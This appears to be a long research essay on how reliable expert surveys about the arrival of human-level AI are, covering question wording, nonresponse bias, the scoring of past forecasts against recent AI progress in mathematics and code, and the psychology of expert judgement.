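0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

A panelist who gave the most likely share instead of the average would answer 10%, and one who misread the question as asking for a probability would answer 25%. Because the same belief can produce three different answers, nobody can tell from the published 23% what the experts thought.

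A co-author of the report defended the question on the forum, arguing that people will disagree in 2030 about whether progress was "rapid", which makes a forecast about it hard to score, whereas researchers can count panelists' votes. The co-author also thought it legitimate to present the results as the probability that each scenario would best match reality. By 2 December the institute had nevertheless changed the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

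Another criticism in the post was that the scenarios might push people towards expecting fast progress. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. No scenario describes stagnation. The report's author replied that respondents were choosing the "best matching" scenario, so the slow one covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Neither side could say how much the choice of scenarios mattered, because the institute had used only one version. The author said that LEAP would include experiments on wording.

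To show how much wording can matter, the critic pointed to a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues at the same institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Those figures are for extinction from any cause, but Grace and colleagues report that the college graduates in the study also gave estimates of the risk from AI that differed almost a millionfold.

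Karger and colleagues changed the examples and the answer format together, so we can't tell which had the effect. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader suggested testing the two changes separately, for instance by using the "1 in X" format with common events as examples. An institute employee, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it would be smaller for experts, who had mostly formed a view beforehand.

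AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one instance of the effect, and that a person who means 0.0001% would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. An effect this large is possible only for very small probabilities. Nobody could go from a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 to one in several million without completely changing their mind. The thousandfold difference in the 2016 ESPAI was similarly between 10% and a number close to zero.

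### Who answers

The ESPAI's response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. These rates are ordinary compared with those in a review of 199 surveys cited by Grace and colleagues, which gives a median of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues, who also surveyed thousands of AI researchers, got a 4% response rate.

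A low response rate does harm only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. If r is the response rate, the error in an average is

(1 − r) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

Suppose respondents give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and non-respondents would have said 40%. The survey's figure would then be 8.5 percentage points above the average for everyone invited if 15% responded, and 4 points above it if 60% did.

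Nobody knows what non-respondents think about HLMI, but Grace and colleagues compared them with respondents by looking up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common, although only about one in ten people in either sample was a woman. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely, according to AI Impacts.

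These differences matter only if the people missing from the survey would have given different dates. Citations and time in the field made no statistically significant difference to forecasts of HLMI, but each group compared had only about 35 to 65 people, so the comparisons could have missed a moderate difference. Women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, both good and bad, but that doesn't show when they expected it to arrive.

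Region did make a difference. In 2023, people with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They responded at 84% of the usual rate, so the published date should be slightly too late. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region is known, and would have made up about 46% if they had responded at the usual rate. Those seven extra percentage points would make the overall date less than a year earlier.

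The regional difference was much larger in 2016, when the combined forecast put HLMI 30 years away (2046) among respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years away (2090) among those who had studied in North America. Respondents who had studied in Asia also gave earlier dates in 2022, and Grace and colleagues don't offer a reason.

### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Critics have worried more about respondents' opinions than their demographics, because they suspect that people who fear AI are more willing to fill in a survey about its future. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, said he had read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, and objected that some required him to assume HLMI would be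 built. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard", and complained that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

AI Impacts has received money from funders concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, which added to the suspicion. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told the magazine that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

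AI Impacts replied to the charge in 2025. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have quit when they got to the questions about extinction. Another 492 people, about 15% of everyone who opened the survey, left without answering anything, and they could see only the first three pages. In 2022 the organisers tested invitations with different logos, including that of an institute well known for its worries about AI, and the response rate hardly changed.

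The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey put the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. AI Impacts' best evidence that this figure isn't due to people who took the survey because they fear AI is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those respondents are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey because of such fears.

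This is a good answer about risk, but AI Impacts doesn't give the equivalent comparison for dates. Researchers can have strong views on when HLMI will arrive without being worried about it, and those excited by the subject may be as eager to answer as those frightened by it.

Other figures help put an upper limit on the possible bias. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even on the unrealistic assumption that all of them were certain it would exist by 2047, removing them would lower the average probability for that year from 50% to about 46%. The 50% date would then be several years later, but not decades later.

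That calculation can't detect people who didn't respond because they thought the whole subject was nonsense. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 did, and two mentioned the consequences they expected from such research, for example that it would distract from present problems. AI Impacts takes this to mean that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had reasons connected with their opinions, but doubts the share was really that high. If that 10% would all have given HLMI no chance by 2047, and the other non-respondents agreed with the respondents, the true average would again be about 46%.

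So the dates would be heavily biased only if many more sceptics stayed away than AI Impacts thinks, or if busy people with no strong views would have given quite different dates. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing how the results change. If the larger payment brought in many more people and the 50% date stayed near 2047, the objection would be very weak.

### People who chose the subject

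Unlike the ESPAI's organisers, some pollsters have surveyed people at gatherings for those interested in human-level AI. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect people who work on AGI to predict early dates: those who think it achievable soon are more likely to take it up, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers do the most relevant work, so they may know something that other AI researchers don't.

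The choice of respondents made a modest difference in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom's respondents from the AGI conferences gave 2040, ten years earlier than the most-cited AI authors. The AGI group's response rate was 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. This is consistent with interested people answering more readily, but a questionnaire is also harder to ignore at a conference than in an inbox. An interested audience doesn't always give an early date. At a 2011 Oxford conference on the effects of machine intelligence, a group of 35 people gave 2050, the same year as the most-cited authors.

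The difference has grown to 17 years, with AI safety leaders forecasting 2033 and LEAP's experts 2050. Most safety leaders aren't trying to build AGI, so over-optimism about their own projects can't be the reason. More likely, many of them went into AI safety because they expected AGI soon.

### Which matters more

The table compares the effects by the number of years between the 50% dates and by the ratio of the longer wait to the shorter one.

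| Comparison | Difference | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations or all tasks, 2023 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| Giving probabilities or years, 2023 | 17 years | 2.0 |
| Studied in North America or Asia, 2016 | 44 years | 2.5 |
| Studied elsewhere or in Asia, 2023 | 11 years | About 1.6 |
| Most-cited authors or AGI conferences, 2012–13 | 10 years | 1.4 |
| LEAP experts or AI safety leaders, 2026 | 17 years | 3.4 |
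| Conferences new to the ESPAI or original ones, 2023 | 3 months | 1.0 |

(The 1.6 is an estimate from the 11-year difference and the overall wait of 24 years.)

Measured in years, asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the answer by far the most, but differences in years tend to shrink as the expected date gets closer. Measured by ratio, surveying AI safety leaders instead of a broad panel matters almost as much. Part of that second ratio comes from the two surveys' different definitions of AGI. But LEAP's experts gave 2050 on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, their date would be later and the ratio higher.

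The effects of wording are also better established than the effects of who is asked. The ESPAI assigns its wordings at random, so we know that the questions caused the difference. AI safety leaders and people who studied in Asia may differ from other respondents in many ways, so those rows show only that the groups disagree.

Survey organisers can partly correct for an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to groups that were less likely to respond, as in the calculation for Asia. They can't correct for wording this way, because nobody knows which version comes closest to what respondents believe. The equal weight that the ESPAI gives to years and probabilities is therefore only a convention.

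Individual researchers differ even more than most of these groups do. Adamczewski found that among people who answered the same question in 2023, about how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, 15% said 7 or less and another 15% said 50 or more. Many don't seem to realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked people to compare their own forecast for HLMI with a typical colleague's, 44% saw "not much" disagreement and only 10% saw "a lot".

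## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. In 2016, AI researchers predicted fairly well how many of 32 narrow milestones machines would reach by early 2023, but not which ones. Since 2022, most groups of forecasters have expected slower progress in text, code and mathematics than occurred. Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be checked yet because their dates haven't come, though some old ones have failed.

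### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median answer of an expert poll. He did not adjust dates for partial AI or superintelligence, because the list contained about as many of one as of the other. For phrases like "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the person meant a range or a deadline.

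The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. They also found little support for the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

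Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) points out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at the prediction, and took "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree this was a mistake, and Armstrong produced a new breakdown.

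| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

So experts and non-experts did give different dates, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". The table doesn't show whose dates were better.

The 15 failures don't show how often such predictions fail, either. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so only predictions that it would arrive by then could have failed. A 1970 prediction that it would arrive in 2100 couldn't yet have been proved wrong. AI Impacts says published predictions are probably biased toward early dates, partly because optimistic ones are more likely to get published. Hardly any of the computer scientists Michie polled in 1972 expected human-level AI in less than twenty years.

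### Scoring the 2016 survey

The 2016 ESPAI is easier to check because it asked about 32 narrow tasks, many of them expected within a few years. Patrick Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could manage it within a year, so Levermore allowed a year's lag and compared what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023 with the forecasts for the first five and a half years. By his count, AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts.

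Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Four of the milestones illustrate the calculation.

| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Forecast used | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
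| Beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 50% | No | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| Write simple Python code | 3, 10, 20 | 10% | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 15, 35, 55 | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The Brier score for these four is their average, 0.27, and the score for all 32 milestones is 0.21. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

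Levermore's method is a little unfair to the researchers. They gave Python code a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, so they presumably thought the chance within five and a half years was well above 10%. Levermore didn't fit curves to their answers, so he rounded this down to 10%.

He then recalculated the score with different dates. It was 0.27 with every date 1.5 times as far away and 0.29 with every date 1.5 times closer, so the researchers had judged the general pace about right. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, the score rose to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers also knew which areas would progress fastest.

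That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once and got a bad score by chance. With his rounding, the average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance would have scored 0.21, the same as the researchers. Nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right figure, so the researchers deserve credit for getting the total nearly right, but their opinions about individual tasks added little to their accuracy.

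Six milestones account for about 70% of the total error. The researchers' forecasts for these rounded down to 10%, but all six happened: transcribing speech, creating video of a scene from a new angle, writing Python code, explaining moves in a computer game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. Seven other milestones had a forecast of 50%. Three of those happened, but three video-game tasks and folding laundry did not.

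### The same questions in 2022

The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 forecasts himself and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six later. In the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions, he found that nine milestones had come earlier than expected and none later. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did.

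Some of those milestones seemed to have been met before the survey began. In 2019, an AI called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, and all three judges Alexander mentions agreed that this met the poker milestone. In 2022, the median respondent still expected that milestone to be met in 2027. By 2021, AI had also learned to write simple sorting programs and to group unfamiliar objects, but respondents expected both in 2025.

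Respondents may have been confused by questions about things that had already happened, and assumed that the questions meant something harder. Alexander replies that they did no better on milestones that were still to come. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five new milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

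AI Impacts assigns tasks at random, so someone who works on computer vision may have to give a date for poker. This could explain why respondents hadn't heard of Pluribus. But HLMI covers every task, so anyone who forecasts it also has to judge areas outside their own speciality.

Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds about right for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for a typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had been forecasting a fixed date and learned nothing new. On this account, the 2016 respondents' success was partly luck, because their usual answer for a moderately hard task happened to be correct that year.

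### Did researchers miss AlphaGo?

The median respondent to the 2016 survey put its Go milestone eight and a half years away. Some people think this shows that AI researchers expected AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, to arrive about a decade later than it did.

But the question was about a much harder achievement, beating the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". The full wording, which Grace and colleagues reprint, names AlphaGo and includes an estimate that it had played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. So respondents knew about AlphaGo and were predicting when a program could do as well with about one two-thousandth of the practice. Alexander still counted this milestone as unmet when he graded the forecasts.

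### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters have been accurate on other subjects, so they might do better than AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared 89 superforecasters with 80 experts on AI, biological and nuclear risks, climate change and catastrophic risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally joined teams that mixed the two. The organisers offered rewards for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

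When the institute scored the short-range questions in 2025, it found no meaningful difference in accuracy between the two groups overall, and both had underestimated AI. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The Olympiad result surprised them most. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

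Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, also seem to predict AI less well than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis that compared their forecasts with a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened. The forecasters beat the rule by 1.25 points across all 1,373 questions studied, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may just have been harder.

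People who follow AI closely made more accurate forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, checked 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
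| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

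The survey's forecasts of benchmark scores were good, although some respondents had newer information than others. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During that time OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. This made a score of 40% much easier to predict for anyone who answered after the announcement.

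The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's starting figure was several months out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the fastest growth that many respondents assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion.

Epoch AI also found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A year of test scores therefore couldn't show which group was right about HLMI. People can agree on how fast the scores will rise and still disagree about how much the tests have to do with human-level AI.

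### Eighteen months of underestimates

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' recent forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they say "six months", readers should expect six to eighteen months.

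Todd is a LEAP panelist, and some of the forecasts he checked were his own. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% a year before that.

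The FrontierMath miss is odd. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but more than six months earlier, the 421 people in Epoch AI's study had given a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025. Todd says he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The length of tasks that AI can complete also grew faster than LEAP's experts forecast in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by early May, AI had nearly reached the level that the median expert expected for December.

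Even *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge, and a sceptic might have picked other forecasts to check. But he also includes forecasts about economic growth and employment, on which cautious forecasters were right. Most of them expected no large effect from AI by now, and there hasn't been one.

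### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics provides the clearest example of a long-range forecast that was far too late. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of top journals by 2066. The median forecast in 2022 was 2037.

The 2023 ESPAI added a harder question about when AI could solve one problem from a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2023. Grace and colleagues ranked all the milestones by their 50% dates. Publishable theorems came immediately before HLMI, which had a date of 2047, and the famous problem came immediately after it. Respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a new house before it could produce publishable theorems.

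AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round of the survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports a median date of about 2054 for solving a famous problem.

LEAP's 2025 question was easier, since AI only had to solve a Millennium Prize problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance of happening by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports 81% for the most optimistic quarter of the experts and 30% for the least optimistic quarter.

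| Asked | Who | What AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ESPAI | Solve a famous problem without further human input | 50% some time after 2047 |
| December 2024 | ESPAI | Solve a famous problem | 50% by about 2054 |
| 2025 | LEAP experts | Solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist | 60% by 2040 |
| June 2026 | 17 Metaculus users | Solve one independently and have the proof published in a journal | 50% by December 2035 |

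(The last row comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Its requirement of journal publication could add a year or more to the date.)

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The model proved that they don't, because a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that thousands of AI agents worked on the problem in parallel for 88 hours.

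In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released an AI-assisted proof for the version with no outside force. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists all three results among the problems resolved that year with substantial help from AI.

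These results clearly meet LEAP's condition, so the median expert's forecast of 60% has a squared error of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The squared error is 0.04 for the optimists' 81% and 0.49 for the pessimists' 30%.

Whether the proofs meet the ESPAI's condition depends on what counts as human input. Alpöge says he guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude overtook him near the end, so that proof probably doesn't qualify. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is more likely to qualify, but Buckmaster accuses the company of copying an unusual approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the idea.

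If the Navier–Stokes proof counts, the forecast was off by even more, because the survey asked when a lab could solve such a problem within a year. OpenAI solved this one in September 2026, so the task was arguably feasible by late 2025, about a year after researchers gave a median date of 2054.

AI may also have reached the easier milestone of proving publishable theorems. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. However, the ESPAI's milestone requires AI to "routinely" produce results that meet the standard of top journals, and decent results don't.

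LEAP panelists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, perhaps within a year and a half. He was nearly right about the date, though another company solved one first. Other forecasters doubted such statements because they came from a company with something to sell. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving one of the problems by December 2027 because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

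Many mathematicians still expected slower progress in July 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes interviews with more than 20 of them at their field's main conference. By then, AI had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and found a counterexample to another in algebra, but a fair number of them seemed to expect AI to keep complementing human talent rather than replace it.

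In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose resolution is almost impossible to forecast. They argued that people can estimate how long a project will take if it mainly requires a lot of work, but not when someone will have a necessary insight. They recommended much wider margins of error for forecasts that depend on insight. Those margins have to extend towards earlier dates as well as later ones.

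### What this implies for human-level AI

The forecasts that turned out too early were mostly about games and robots, and those that turned out too late were mostly about text, code and mathematics. Part of this pattern comes from the forecast dates, because a forecast can't be shown to be too early until its date has passed. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry within about six years, so by 2023 that forecast could already be shown to be too early. They expected publishable theorems to take 50 years, so the only error anyone could have noticed by now is that the forecast was too late. Some other distant forecasts may be far too early, but nobody will know for decades.

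The forecast dates can't explain the whole pattern, though. In 2016 the median forecast was ten years for each of four tasks: writing Python code, answering open-ended questions, assembling any LEGO set, and beating the fastest runners in a 5-kilometre race. By Levermore's count, AI could do the first two by early 2023 but not the other two.

HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it won't arrive any sooner if they master mathematics thirty years early but take as long as expected to learn house wiring, unless better AI also speeds up work on robots. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so the recent errors are a stronger reason to expect AGI by that definition before the panel's median date of 2050. They don't show how much earlier, because progress was fastest on problems where a computer can check the answer, and many office jobs don't consist of such problems.

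The early parts of the HLMI forecasts can now be checked, but they are a very weak test. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it didn't arrive. Their squared error is therefore 0.01, while a 1% forecast would have scored 0.0001. Both are close to a perfect score of 0, so they hardly help to decide whose forecast for 2050 to believe. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

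## How much weight should expert opinion carry?

AI researchers' opinions deserve considerable weight on what current methods can do, and much less on when human-level AI will arrive. Nearly all the dates in their long-range forecasts are still in the future, so we can't yet judge the forecasts by results. But psychologists who have studied experts in many other fields broadly agree about when an expert's judgement is reliable.

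### When does an expert's judgement deserve trust?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how professionals' intuitions go wrong. Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree when they began writing together, but mostly didn't. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that people develop real skill only if their environment is regular enough for present signs to reliably indicate what will happen next, and they have long practice with quick, clear feedback.

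A fire commander who thinks a building is about to collapse finds out within minutes whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein put share prices and long-term political events at the other extreme, as they consider both practically unpredictable.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Intelligence alone doesn't make someone an expert. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, distinguish expertise from pure reasoning ability because expertise has to come from experience and training.

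Only some professions meet these conditions. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. He found good performance among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some of their tasks well and others badly.

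AI researchers probably belong on both lists too. The table assesses two of the tasks people give them by some of the features that Shanteau associated with good performance.

| Feature | Improving an AI system | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt feedback | Usually within days or months | After decades |
| Repetition | Many experiments a year | Happens once |
| Predictability | Fairly good for small changes | Depends on inventions, money and politics |
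| Agreement about what to look at | Shared tests, though imperfect ones | No agreed definition |

A researcher who changes a network's design can train it and see whether it beats the old one, but a researcher who said in 2016 that HLMI would take 45 years has to wait until 2061 to see whether the forecast was right. Kahneman and Klein give a similar example from finance. An analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced, and may not realize they lack the second skill.

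Armstrong and Sotala conclude that experts can't be expected to do well at predicting when AI will arrive. They quote a Boeing engineer, who presumably knew a great deal about planes, saying that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, an airliner that held ten people.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. AI forecasts may have a milder form of this problem, because a prediction that AI will arrive soon attracts money and talent, which bring it closer. Sarma and colleagues point out that the chip industry planned around Moore's law, the prediction of steadily denser chips, and that Gordon Moore himself came to call it more or less self-fulfilling.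 So if a forecast of an early date came true, that wouldn't prove the forecaster had understood the technology.

### Long-range forecasts in politics

The best-known evidence about long-range forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he spent almost twenty years collecting and checking experts' predictions. He typically gave them three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and asked how likely each was. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers on long-term political events. They conclude that such forecasting is impossible because history depends too much on accidents, such as the sex of the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

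Later results suggest this is too pessimistic. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers had chosen things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

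It isn't obvious whether forecasting AI is more like forecasting nuclear weapons or the breakup of states. Specialists can often see a nuclear weapon coming because a country needs years and large industrial plants to make one, whereas a state can break up in months. AI also needs large industrial plants, and outsiders can count data centres and chips. But specialists on nuclear weapons know roughly what it takes to build a bomb, and nobody knows what it takes to build human-level AI. The result for nuclear weapons is therefore a better reason to trust specialists' forecasts of computing power than their forecasts of HLMI.

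Other old forecasts don't help much. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that historical long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score. Even precise ones can be hard to check, for example because there are no reliable records of what happened.

### Does it help to ask thousands of people?

Even if each researcher's forecast is poor, the average might be good. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other settings. Averaging helps because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. It doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If a hundred people measure a table with the same misprinted ruler, their average will still include the ruler's error.

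Suppose n people make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. If r is 0, one person's error says nothing about another's, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same error. Let σ² be the average squared error of one person. The average squared error of the group's mean answer is then

σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m people with unrelated errors, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

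m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI had a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of respondents would be 2,778 divided by 278.7, or about 10. Their average would be only about as accurate as that of ten people whose errors were uncorrelated. Inviting more people would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 10.

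The last column of the table supposes that a typical individual forecast is 30 years out.

| Correlation | Effective number, 100 people | Effective number, 2,778 people | Typical error of the 2,778 people's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,778 | 7 months |
| 0.01 | 50 | 97 | 3 years |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 9.5 years |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 16 years |

With a correlation of 0.1, averaging still cuts the typical error from 30 years to 9.5, but nearly all of that improvement comes from the first hundred people.

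The 0.1 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation between errors in HLMI forecasts, because we won't know anyone's error until HLMI arrives. Respondents disagree widely, so their individual errors must be large, but we can't tell from their disagreement how large their shared error is.

The experiments on wording suggest that shared errors are substantial. In 2023, half the respondents gave years and half gave probabilities, and the two groups' dates were 17 years apart. At least one group must be wrong by eight and a half years or more, and inviting more people wouldn't have closed the gap.

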